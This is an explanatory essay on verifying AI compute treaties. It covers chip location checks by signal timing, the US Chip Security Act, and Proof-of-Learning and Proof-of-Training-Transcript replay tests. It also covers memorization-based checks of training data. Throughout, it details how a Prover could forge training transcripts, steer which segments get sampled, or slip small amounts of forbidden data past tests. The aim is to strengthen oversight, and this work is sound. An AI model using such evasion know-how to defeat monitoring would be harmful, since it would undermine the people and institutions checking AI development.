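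If the allegations are true, they describe the kind of gap that a directory should close. The first sale would be on record, with a real buyer in a permitted country, and the record would become false only later. But a Verifier needs to know how many chips are missing in total. Prosecutors only need to prove particular shipments, so a court case can show that diversion happens without showing whether it amounts to 0.03% or 3% of the stock.

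Someone who can rent chips over the internet also has no need to smuggle them. In November 2026, the US Department of Commerce issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies and other restricted entities from using advanced American chips remotely. The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) as the end of a long-standing loophole. A rented chip can be in the directory with the right owner and address while somebody else decides what it computes, and counting and locating chips will not reveal this. Weight snapshots would record the training, but the owner would have to get the transcript from the customer.

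The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay creating superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and it depends on keeping undeclared compute small. At the optimistic end of its 80% confidence interval, the group estimates that the parties might hold the unmonitored share of the world's compute to 0.1%.

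Even that would leave enough chips for a substantial run. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, 0.1% would be 10,000, which at full speed could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in just under four months and 10²⁷ in a little over three years. A treaty with this level of control could plausibly enforce a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, but enforcing one of 10²⁶ would depend on the undeclared chips being scattered among owners who could not combine them.

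Such a combination is most likely under a government. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter expected that the US and Chinese governments could both build covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than outsiders have. Another objected that a much more efficient learning algorithm might make modest hardware sufficient. If so, even an accurate count would not be reassuring, because the remaining chips could do more than the people who set the threshold had assumed.

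### Checking where a chip is

Between inspections, a chip could report its own location. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which servers in known places send the chip a message and measure how long it takes to return a signed reply.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore messages a chip and gets a reply within four milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,200 kilometers, so the chip is within 600 kilometers of the server and cannot be in mainland China. A reply after 40 milliseconds would not rule China out, because the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometers away. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Verifiers would therefore need servers fairly close to every approved site, and could use several servers to narrow the area.

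This method's advantages over a visit are that nobody has to enter the data center, the reply can reveal only a general location, and the Verifier can check every participating chip instead of a sample. Its main weakness is that if someone extracts the private key, a signed reply no longer shows where the chip itself is. Scher and Thiergart therefore think the method probably needs better protection against tampering, either in new AI chips or in a second processor attached to existing ones. By contrast, inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately, if governments let them in.

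A chip that has left its approved location would probably stop replying, but a chip that is broken, switched off or in a data center with no outside connection might not reply either. A missing reply is useful evidence only if the owner has to explain it and an inspector is allowed to check in person.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require something of this kind for exported chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the bill becoming law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the main options as facility inspections, company statements, and location signals.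 Under the strictest option, a chip would signal its location whenever it comes online.

These options would give a Verifier very different evidence. A company's statement is only another declaration, and location signals are only as trustworthy as the chip. Inspections could support the statistics above, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text requires only "periodic" audits, not random or short-notice ones. An owner might therefore have time to move hardware before the auditors arrive. Rehman, who has no legal training, also notes that the Department of Commerce would choose among the options and would need only one.

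Another provision would let the department keep a record of the location and user of every advanced chip that the United States exports. This record is the closest thing in the bill to a chip-owner directory, and Rehman argues that it should be compulsory because a later treaty could build on it. The record would still omit chips that stay in the United States, including those of the American laboratories that a foreign Verifier would most want to inspect.

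The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and described its tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois and a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the account.

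In December 2025 Nvidia announced a related product, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country a chip is in. The company confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Locating chips is easier when their owners want to find them than when their owners want to hide them. Foster's account, if accurate, undercuts the claim that location checks are infeasible, but it doesn't show how well they would work against a state trying to evade them.

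The deadlines suggest that Congress expects the stronger mechanisms to take time. Rehman notes that the March text would require the first mechanisms after a year, while the original bill would have required them after 180 days. The department would also have two years to assess more advanced mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so those might not become compulsory until about four years after the law takes effect.

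In the summer of 2026, lawmakers moved to attach the act and two other export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Chow (2026) reported China's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. In early December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On December 9, The Business Times reported that the House's final version of the defense bill included all three and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. One of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced chip would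 need a license to operate and could not connect until someone had verified it.

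## Proving which training run produced the weights

The monitoring plan works only if inspectors can tell a true training transcript from a false one. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the proposed tests replay only parts of it. They build on Proof-of-Learning, a method for settling disputes about who trained a model.

### Proof-of-Learning

Someone who steals a finished model has its weights but not the history of how they came about. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the real owner prove ownership by producing that history. During training, the owner saves a checkpoint every k steps and records the settings and the data in each batch. To test the record, the Verifier loads a checkpoint Wₜ, trains it for k steps with the recorded data and settings, and compares the result W′ₜ₊ₖ with the next stored checkpoint.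 The segment passes if

d(Wₜ₊ₖ, W′ₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

Here d is a distance between two sets of weights, such as the square root of the summed squared differences, and δ is a tolerance for the small rounding differences in an honest replay. Honest developers fail the test if δ is too small. But if δ approaches the distance between two models trained separately on the same data, passing the test doesn't show which run produced the weights.

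Jia and colleagues measured the gap between these extremes using small image-recognition networks. When they replayed single steps of the smaller network's training, the largest error was about 0.1% of the distance between separately trained models. When they replayed the whole run of 78,000 steps from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, the error was more than 95% of that distance. Comparing only the final weights would therefore be useless, so the Verifier needs checkpoints from during the run.

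Let E be the number of passes through the training data, S the number of steps in each pass, and |W| the size of a checkpoint. The owner then has to store

(E × S / k) × |W|

and a Verifier that replays Q segments from each pass repeats E × Q × k steps. In the experiments, E was 200 and S was 390. The larger network, ResNet-50, has about 23 million weights, or 92 megabytes at four bytes each. With a checkpoint every 39 steps, the owner stores 2,000 checkpoints, or 184 gigabytes, and replaying one segment per pass repeats a tenth of the training. With one checkpoint per pass, storage falls to about 18 gigabytes, but a single segment is now a whole pass, so the Verifier can no longer sample within it.

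Replaying a tenth of the steps can still expose nearly all of the data. Each pass goes through the same images in a new order, so after 200 passes the replayed segments will include practically every image at least once. In a run that used each document only once, they would include about a tenth of the documents.

### Shavit's version of the problem

Shavit calls the test that compute monitoring needs *Proof-of-Training-Transcript*. He writes a transcript as T = {M, D, W}. M contains everything else needed to repeat the run, including the settings, the random seed and the measure of error that training tries to reduce. D is the sequence of data batches, and W is the set of checkpoints. A protocol consists of rules R for how the Prover trains and reports, and a test V that the Verifier applies to the transcript and the target weights Wₜ. The definition has four parts:

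- The test accepts a true transcript with high probability: Pr[V(T, Wₜ) = accept] > 1 − δ₁, for some small δ₁.
- A transcript T′ = {M′, D′, W′} counts as false if it differs substantially from the true one in its data, its settings or both. For the data, this means d₁(D, D′) ≥ δ₃, where d₁ counts how many data points someone would have to insert or delete to turn one sequence into the other. For the settings, it means d₂(M, M′) ≥ δ₄, where d₂ is some measure of how far apart they are.
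- The protocol is *J-efficient* if the test takes at most time J.
- It is *F-hard* if no algorithm A that starts from the true transcript can, in less than time F, produce a false one that passes with probability Pr[V(A(T), Wₜ) = accept] > 1 − δ₂.

The last condition excludes only forgeries that pass with probability above 1 − δ₂. If δ₂ were 0.01, a test that a forger could pass 98% of the time would still meet the condition. The definition protects the Verifier only if δ₂ is close to 1. For instance, a δ₂ of 0.95 limits a forger's chance of passing to 5%. Shavit specifies that δ₁ should be small but sets no size for δ₂.

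The choice of δ₃ also matters, because the definition tolerates any smaller difference in the data. The laboratory in the earlier example trained on 10 trillion tokens. If δ₃ were 0.1% of the data, the laboratory could misreport almost 10 billion tokens without its transcript counting as false, and it might need no more biological sequence data than that.

Proof-of-Training-Transcript is harder than Proof-of-Learning because the Prover knows more than a thief does and may be willing to spend more. The thief has only the finished weights and perhaps the unordered data, while the Prover has the complete true transcript and can use it to construct a false one. A thief gains nothing from a forgery that costs more than training a new model, but a government that wants a forbidden model might accept spending twice the training cost if nobody found out. F therefore has to be far larger than the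 cost of the run. The Prover would also have to do the extra computation for a forgery on chips that the Verifier doesn't monitor, or explain the snapshots it leaves behind.

The Verifier also starts with less information than in Proof-of-Learning, since each chip logs only its own share of the weights. Someone could try to build a false model that matches the real one in that share and differs everywhere else. Shavit expects this to be about as hard as forging the whole transcript, because the invented weights would need their own plausible training history and would have to send the right signals to the real share at every step. This is an intuition, and he has no proof of it.

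### Making a false transcript harder to produce

One of Shavit's rules would require the Prover to generate the starting weights from a short number, the seed, using a known formula, and to report the seed. The Verifier could then generate the same weights and compare them with the Prover's. Without such a rule, a transcript could begin partway through a run and omit the earlier computing and data.

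Jia and colleagues used a statistical test of whether the starting weights look random. It could distinguish the smaller network from a newly initialized one after about seven training steps, and the larger one after a single step. But weights can pass a randomness test regardless of where they came from. Requiring a short seed that generates the starting weights is a stronger check, because nobody can encode billions of chosen weights in a short seed.

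Many runs start from an existing model, so Jia and colleagues also require a proof for that model, and so on back to random weights. The chances of passing multiply along this chain. If each of five honest transcripts passes with 95% probability, the whole chain passes only 77% of the time, so the Verifier needs a very low false-alarm rate.

The Prover could also commit to its settings and data before training starts. The chip's firmware would log a hash of them, which would prove that the commitment came before the snapshot. When it commits, the Prover doesn't know what weights the run will produce or when a chip will record them, so it cannot prepare a false training history that leads to those weights. This works for text that a developer has collected in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its training data during the run, and Shavit sees no obvious way to extend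 the idea to such data.

The Verifier also benefits because the Prover has to submit its transcript before it knows what the tests will be. The Verifier can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. A covert adversary that can defeat every published test could still be caught by a secret one. Secret tests may be hard to combine with confidentiality, though, because a Prover that fears theft will want to read any program that handles its weights, which would reveal the test.

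Shavit also suggests asking the Prover for details that aren't in the transcript, such as extra checkpoints between two recorded ones, with prediction errors that fall gradually from one to the next. A Prover with a true transcript could compute these on its own chips, but one with a false transcript might have no valid answer.

### What nobody can yet prove

False transcripts have passed early versions of Proof-of-Learning. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which the method's inventors co-wrote, concludes that better rules cannot make it provably secure without a deeper understanding of how training works, because each assumption behind the test leads to an unsolved problem.

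One of these problems is choosing the tolerance. Fang and colleagues proved that, for any share of honest steps the Verifier wants to accept, there is a smallest tolerance that achieves it. But nobody knows how to calculate it, because the errors depend on the hardware and software and change during training. They also tried a tolerance that varies with the size of each update. The Verifier accepts a step only if the difference between the recorded and replayed updates is smaller than either update, which also means their directions are less than 60 degrees apart. This rule stopped every attack known at the time, but they could not show that it was the best possible rule or that it would stop new attacks.

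Replaying only a sample of the segments can also miss false ones. Jia and colleagues had the Verifier replay the segments with the largest changes in the weights, expecting false records to show up there. Fang and colleagues showed that a Prover can influence which segments such a rule selects. To skip any steps safely, the Verifier would need a subset whose validity guarantees that all the other steps are valid, and nobody knows how to find one. Random selection is harder to influence, but it only limits the share of false segments. If one segment in a transcript of 1,000 were false, 30 random replays would find it 3% of the time.

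Finally, a formal guarantee would have to show that knowing the finished weights doesn't help anyone construct a valid training history with less computation than training takes. Whether many different training paths can lead to the same weights is an open question in learning theory. Fang and colleagues found no practical attack that exploits this possibility, but they studied Proof-of-Learning, where the forger lacks the true transcript. Forgery can only be easier in compute monitoring, where the forger has it.

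They consider commitments, especially to the data, a promising direction. Two years later, the survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed making Proof-of-Learning scalable and making it resistant to forgery as open problems.

### Why replays diverge

The order in which a chip adds numbers can change the total, because the chip rounds after each addition. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different totals for 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they add billions of numbers at every step, and each step starts from the rounded results of the last.

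The order of addition can vary even on a single chip. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, says most of this variation occurs in the part of each step that calculates the corrections. There, many processor cores add their results to a shared total, often in whatever order they finish.

Different types of chip also divide the work differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got identical results from repeated runs on one type of Nvidia chip, but the same software, data order and seed produced different models across three types. They attribute this to differences in the number and size of the chips' computing units, which change how the software splits up a calculation, and to differences in memory, which change the timing.

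Text generation has another source of variation. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab found that a model's answers vary mainly because the number of requests processed together keeps changing (summarized in Willison, 2025). This matters less in ordinary training, where the transcript fixes the size of every batch, than in reinforcement learning, where the Verifier may have to reproduce the text the model generated for its own training as well as the updates that followed.

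### Deterministic training

Developers can remove much of this variation by making the software add numbers in a fixed order. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for users of its AI chips, distinguishes repeating the same course of training from matching every bit. Fixing the random seeds adds little overhead and achieves the first goal on the same hardware and software. Matching every bit also requires restricting how the chip calculates.

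Jia and colleagues tried the deterministic functions available in 2021. Over a whole run, these reduced the smaller network's replay error from about 95% to 57% of the distance between separately trained models, but didn't reduce the larger network's error. The functions also made training take much more computing and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

DeepSeek has since written its own low-level programs, called *kernels*, for the V4 models. Each core now adds to its own storage area instead of a shared total, and the software combines the results in a fixed order. DeepSeek made training, later fine-tuning and text generation match bit for bit, and describes the performance overhead as "minimal". It did this to find bugs and trace sudden jumps in the training error, so developers have their own reasons to adopt deterministic training.

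The published overhead percentages are mostly for text generation rather than training. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of 34.35% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, a program for running language models, compared with 61.5% for the original Thinking Machines version. *Detent* (2026) presents a system that runs at "near-stock speed" and lists several projects that make the text-generation and training software used in reinforcement learning agree exactly.

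*Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) names one library, RepDL, that makes both training and text generation reproducible to the last bit, but reports no known evaluation of a comparable fix for text-to-image models.

If a replay gives exactly the same bits, the Verifier can set δ to zero and compare hashes. A false step in the transcript can then no longer pass by falling within the tolerance, and the Verifier doesn't have to calculate the best tolerance. The Verifier still has to decide which segments to replay, and a different history that leads to the same weights would still pass.

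Exact replay may also require the Verifier's neutral cluster to use the same type of chip and the same software as the original cluster. The neutral cluster will probably be smaller, and dividing a model among fewer chips normally changes the order in which numbers are added. TBIK, one of the projects *Detent* describes, keeps that order the same regardless of how many chips share each calculation.

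### Exact replay on different chips

Srivastava and colleagues developed a way to replay training on a different type of chip and still get identical weights. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than the final model needs and round the result of each layer, which removes most of the small differences between the chips' results. Occasionally a value lies so close to the boundary between two rounded numbers that one chip rounds up and the other down. The trainer therefore records its rounding choices near such boundaries, and the auditor copies them.

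Their auditor repeats the entire run, so the method is unsuitable for routine inspections of very large runs. It does settle disputes efficiently. Both sides store hashes of their checkpoints in a tree, where each upper hash summarizes the two below it. If the top hashes differ, the two sides work down the tree to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. This takes about 20 comparisons for a million checkpoints, and a judge then repeats only the segment that leads to the disputed checkpoint.

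The method gave exact matches across the three types of chip, both for training ResNet-50 from scratch and for fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor corrected only about 20 to 25 roundings per step, although the trainer logged about 92 million values per step for GPT-2. Because the auditor copies the trainer's rounding choices, the trainer has a little influence over the result. Srivastava and colleagues expect this to be too little to plant a chosen behavior in the model, but leave a full analysis to later work.

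The size of the log would be a serious obstacle in a large run. Each step used 512 tokens and produced 18 megabytes of compressed records, or about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, training even a model as small as GPT-2 on 10 trillion tokens would produce about 350 petabytes of records. Almost none of these records are used, so predicting which roundings will differ could shrink the log greatly, but nobody has found a reliable way to do that.

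### Replaying one part of the model

A more recent system, AFTUNE, replays only parts of the model. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (*Trusting What You Cannot See*, 2026) designed it for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model and want to check that it did the work as agreed. AFTUNE divides a run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. During training, the company stores the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the customer their hashes. The customer later picks blocks at random, and a trusted execution environment replays them and checks that the results match within a small tolerance.

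In Shavit's plan, the Verifier can replay one share of a model only together with the rest. AFTUNE eases this restriction. If the Prover has stored all of a block's inputs and outputs, the Verifier can check that block alone on a fairly small machine. Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE on several open-source models and report that it added little overhead to training and that checking took modest resources.

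Their setting is easier than a Verifier's in one important respect: the customer supplied the data and settings and so already knows what should be in the transcript, while a Verifier has to find that out. Scaling up from fine-tuning would also be difficult. If 16,000 two-byte numbers cross a boundary between blocks in each direction for every token, a run of 10 trillion tokens produces 640 petabytes of records at that boundary alone.

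### The cost of checking a large run

Storing only checkpoints takes less space, but the Verifier then has to replay the whole model for each segment. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example trains its model of 500 billion weights in a million steps, each using a batch of 10 million tokens. If it uses Adam, a common method for calculating updates, each checkpoint must also include two running averages per weight. At four bytes per number, one checkpoint takes up 6 terabytes. The table shows what it would require to replay 300 random segments, enough for 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the segments are false.

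| Steps between checkpoints | Storage | Share of the run replayed | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 petabytes | 30% | 262 days |
| 100 | 60 petabytes | 3% | 26 days |
| 10 | 600 petabytes | 0.3% | 2.6 days |

More frequent checkpoints reduce the Verifier's computation but increase the Prover's storage. Deterministic training could improve this trade-off by letting the Prover store a full checkpoint only every 1,000 steps and a 32-byte hash for each step in between. The hashes would add only about 32 megabytes over a million steps. When the Verifier chose a short segment to check, the Prover would recompute its starting weights from the nearest earlier checkpoint, and the Verifier would confirm that they matched the stored hash. This would take computing time, but the Prover could use its own chips.

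Even at the 1% bound, up to 100 billion tokens could be false if they were all in a few segments. Enforcing a rule against a small amount of dangerous data therefore requires many more replays, or a separate test of which data went into the model.

The Prover also has to keep transcripts for its small runs, because a snapshot alone does not show whether it came from a large run or a small one. Shavit expects the storage and replay required to grow in proportion to the Prover's total computing. He thinks developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one, and that states may refuse an agreement if the checks are too burdensome. He therefore also calls for less demanding tests that establish only some properties of a run and trigger a full replay when something looks wrong.

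None of these methods has been shown to work on a training run at the frontier. The language model that Srivastava and colleagues replayed exactly was more than 4,000 times smaller than the one in the example, and they left training across many machines to future work. DeepSeek's kernels show that deterministic training is practical for large models, but DeepSeek uses them to repeat its own calculations with full access to the code. A Verifier would have to check a rival's transcript, which might be false.

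## Proving what data a model was trained on

Replaying a sample of segments takes a lot of compute and can still miss a large amount of forbidden text. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for tests that take little enough compute to apply to every segment of a run. They named the problem *Proof-of-Training-Data*. The Prover hands over its final weights, the ordered dataset D that it claims to have used, its settings and its checkpoints, and the Verifier has to decide whether D is the data that produced those weights.

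Choi and colleagues define a valid protocol as one that accepts an honest report with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and rejects any false report that someone could feasibly compute with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are both far below 1/2. Unlike Shavit's Proof-of-Training-Transcript, this definition does not require the Verifier to check the settings. A report counts as false if even one document differs. Choi and colleagues accept that no efficient test can meet that standard, so they aim to catch reports that are wrong about a substantial fraction of the data. Their tests are heuristics, with no proof that they always work.

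The purpose of Proof-of-Learning is to prove ownership of a model. This is easier than proving what data the model was trained on, because an owner who left a few documents off the list of training data would still be the owner.

The problem also differs from *membership inference*, which means guessing from a finished model whether a particular text was in its training set. A model that predicts a text unusually well may have trained on it, but the text may also just be predictable. The inspector also has to know which text to test. In Proof-of-Training-Data, the Verifier has the full list of declared training texts and copies of the model from before and after it supposedly trained on each one.

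### The memorization test

A model's *loss* on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. Models usually have a lower loss on their training data than on similar text they weren't trained on. Choi and colleagues found that this gap is widest just after the model has trained on a text and then gradually shrinks. A checkpoint's losses are therefore evidence of which data the model trained on shortly before the checkpoint was saved.

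To measure this, the Prover holds back some of the data, the *validation set*, and never trains on it. The memorization score of a text d at a checkpoint W is

M(d, W) = (average loss on the validation set at W) − (loss on d at W)

and its change over segment i, which ends at checkpoint Wᵢ, is

ΔM(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the average validation loss falls from 3.20 to 3.18 during a segment because the model is improving in general. The loss on a document in that segment falls from 3.30 to 3.20, so its score rises from −0.10 to −0.02 and ΔM is 0.08. If the loss on a document from another part of the run falls from 3.30 to 3.28, its ΔM is zero.

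Single documents vary too much to prove anything, so the Verifier samples perhaps 1% of each segment. To estimate how much declared data the Prover skipped, it first finds the cutoff below which the lowest 10% of the validation texts' ΔM values lie. It then calculates F(segment), the fraction of the sampled training texts that fall below the same cutoff. F(validation) is 10% by construction. If the Prover skipped a share κ of the segment, the skipped texts should behave like validation texts, which gives

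F(segment) = (1 − κ) × F(trained texts) + κ × F(validation) ≥ κ × F(validation)

κ ≤ λ = F(segment) / F(validation)

If 5 of 1,000 sampled texts fall below the cutoff, λ is 0.5% divided by 10%, or 0.05, so the Prover skipped at most about 5% of the segment. If it had skipped half, about 50 of the 500 skipped texts would fall below the cutoff, along with two or three of the others, and λ would be slightly above 0.5. A high λ is only an upper limit and doesn't prove that anything is missing, but it tells the Verifier which segments to rerun. (In the paper's printed formula for F, the inequality is reversed and would count the highest scores. The version here follows the paper's text and charts.)

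The tests require calculating the loss on four samples, each 1% of the data. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much computing as training on the same text, so the tests need 1.3% of the computing used for training, not counting any reruns. For the laboratory's run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, they would take 1,000 H100s about 12 days.

### Fixing the order of the data

The Prover might also look for a different, harmless dataset that could honestly have led to the same weights. Choi and colleagues try to rule this out by calculating the random seed from the data:

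s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, and ∘ joins strings. The Prover chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can train on the same data more than once with different seeds. Public formulas then turn the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the data. The last items in that order become the validation set, so the Prover cannot handpick it.

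Changing one character in one document produces a new seed and an unrelated order, so the Prover cannot replace a document later without changing the order of all the others. Because the Prover learns the order only once the dataset is final, it cannot write or arrange texts to push the model in a chosen direction at a particular point in training. It also cannot choose convenient starting weights.

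The Verifier still has to confirm that the Prover used the committed order. It samples texts from a segment and counts how many have a ΔM above the median for the whole dataset. If the order is wrong, about half should be above it. If 600 out of 1,000 are, the probability of this happening by chance is less than one in a billion. The test shows only which segment a text belonged to, so the Prover has to save at least two checkpoints per pass through the data.

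Choi and colleagues argue informally that finding a second valid history would be infeasible for most neural networks, because different starting weights generally lead to very different final weights. The argument fails for simple linear models, which reach nearly the same final weights from any starting weights. The seed also doesn't show that the list is complete, because a Prover could train on the committed data in the right order and on other data as well.

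### What the experiments caught

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, slightly less than one full pass through the dataset. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. They also used published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, which are open and have a documented data order. They simulated several kinds of false report.

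| False report | Amount tested | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs presented as one | Switch after the ninth checkpoint | A jump in the weights, and no memory of earlier segments |
| Invented checkpoints | All those between the fifth and the last | No sign of memorization where it should be strongest |
| Omitted data | 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | λ higher than for an honest segment, even at 5% |
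| Added data of the same kind | 50% of a segment for GPT-2, 3% for the smallest Pythia | Mismatch when the segment is rerun |
| Added data of another kind | 5% of a segment, as computer code | Mismatch when the segment is rerun |

The memorization test could not detect added data, because the Verifier can test only the texts it knows about. Reruns revealed the additions, and the GPT-2 segments containing them also showed an unusually large change in the weights. The added computer code was about 25 million tokens, or 0.3% of the whole run. These were the smallest additions and omissions in the experiments, and nobody has measured how small one must be to escape detection.

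Reruns help only if the Verifier picks the right segments. Choi and colleagues say their method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments and cannot yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors. Combinations of different kinds of false reports might also get past tests that catch each kind separately.

The results for larger models are encouraging. λ was a loose limit for the 70-million-weight Pythia but a tight one for the bigger models. Near the end of training, when each update changes the weights less, the memorization effect became faint in the smallest model but remained clear in the largest. The effect also persisted through a second pass over the same data. However, the largest model was 1/500 the size of the one in the laboratory example, and all the models tested were language models.

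### Small amounts in a huge dataset

The laboratory trained on 10 trillion tokens in a million steps. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, each segment contains 10 billion tokens, so 5% of a segment is 500 million tokens. A rule against training on biological sequence data would need a test that detects much smaller amounts.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every training update. It stores short fingerprints of the weights and of the training software's running averages before and after each update, plus a hash of the batch. The fingerprints after one update must match those before the next, which leaves no gap for undeclared training. Once the record is fixed, a random draw determines whether the system replays the update. In the experiments, it replayed 1% of updates. Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, and training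 on two chips took at most 19% longer than normal.

They report that they were almost certain to detect added, omitted and substituted text in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. But they spread the false data evenly across the run, which makes it easiest for random checks to find. If k updates are false, the chance that a random 1% sample of updates misses them all is 0.99ᵏ, which is 5% for 300 updates but 90% for ten. In the laboratory's run, ten updates could contain 100 million tokens.

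The system also depends on a program that runs on the trainer's own computer, chooses which updates to replay and signs the results. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate this program. That may be reasonable for their purpose of making machine learning research more trustworthy. But a state that owns the computers is a much stronger opponent, and the signed record proves nothing if the assumption fails.

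Both methods have trouble with near-duplicates. Liu and Sharma's system hashes every stretch of consecutive tokens of a fixed length, so an inspector can check whether a given text was in the training data. If the stretches are 50 tokens long, changing one token alters up to 50 hashes, and a translation would probably share none with the original. A negative result therefore rules out only the exact wording. The memorization test probably treats near-copies as matches, because training on a near-copy should also lower the model's loss on the declared version. The Verifier might therefore accept a declared document when the Prover had trained on a slightly different one. Choi and colleagues did not test this.

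### Permitted data

Even with a perfect list of the training data, someone has to examine the data itself to determine whether the developer was allowed to use it. The developer could have labeled a file of biological sequences "web text" before hashing it.

In ZkAudit, a system covered in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer first commits to the dataset and the model's weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request the result of any calculation on the data, such as a count of documents on a forbidden subject.

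In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose that the developer commit in advance to a maximum share of documents that a public classifier may flag. The Verifier would then check a random sample. This works for common types of data but not for rare ones. If the laboratory's 10 trillion tokens make up 10 billion documents, and 10,000 of those are harmful, a sample of 3,000 documents has only a 0.3% chance of including a harmful one.

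Checking all the documents would take little computing. A classifier with 100 million weights needs about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to read 10 trillion tokens, less than 0.01% of what the training run used. The classifier's mistakes are a bigger problem, because if it wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000, it will flag 10 million, far too many for people to review. The rule could instead require developers to leave out everything the classifier flags, which would remove only about 0.1% of their data. Harmful documents that the classifier mistakes for harmless ones would still get through, and a Prover could find such documents by testing its data against a public classifier beforehand. A secret classifier would be harder to fool, but it would raise the same confidentiality problem as other secret tests.

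An alternative is to allow only data from approved sources. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) point out in *ZKPROV* that a proof of correct training doesn't show that the data came from an approved source. In their system, an authority signs a dataset, and the developer proves a link between the model and the signed data without proving every training step. They describe this as statistical evidence that the model must have been exposed to the approved data. That could reassure a hospital that wants a model trained on its own records, but a Verifier enforcing a ban also needs evidence that the model wasn't trained on any other data.

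### Data that the model generates during training

If developers generate synthetic text before the run, they can commit to it like any other data. The Verifier may also want to know which model wrote it and how that model was trained. In reinforcement learning, which makes up a growing part of training, the model keeps generating new text during the run and learning from it. Developers can't commit to that text in advance, because it depends on weights that don't exist yet.

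Choi and colleagues say that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning. They describe a variant for data that arrives in stages, with a new seed for each stage. It works only if each stage contains enough data that the Prover cannot try possible orders until it finds a convenient one. The variant might suit a developer that pauses training to generate a large body of synthetic text, but not one that updates the model after every small batch of answers. The memorization test may also fail, because reinforcement learning makes a model less likely to repeat answers that scored badly, so its loss on those answers could rise after training on them.

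Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the developer commit to the procedure for generating the data instead. The developer would fix the random seeds and settings for generating text, so that the same weights always produce the same answers. The Verifier could then regenerate a sample and compare it with what the developer stored. The developer would also have to commit to how it scores answers. This is simplest for mathematics and programming, where fixed rules can check an answer. If another model does the scoring, that model needs its own verified training history.

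This approach is still an item on a research agenda. It needs exactly reproducible text generation. It would also be incomplete for a model that searches the web or talks to people during training, because the seed does not determine the responses the model receives. The developer would have to record those responses, and the Verifier would need separate evidence that the records were genuine.

### Proofs over committed datasets

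Cryptography could in principle replace these statistical tests. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A developer could use one to prove that training on a committed dataset produced a committed model, without showing either to the Verifier.

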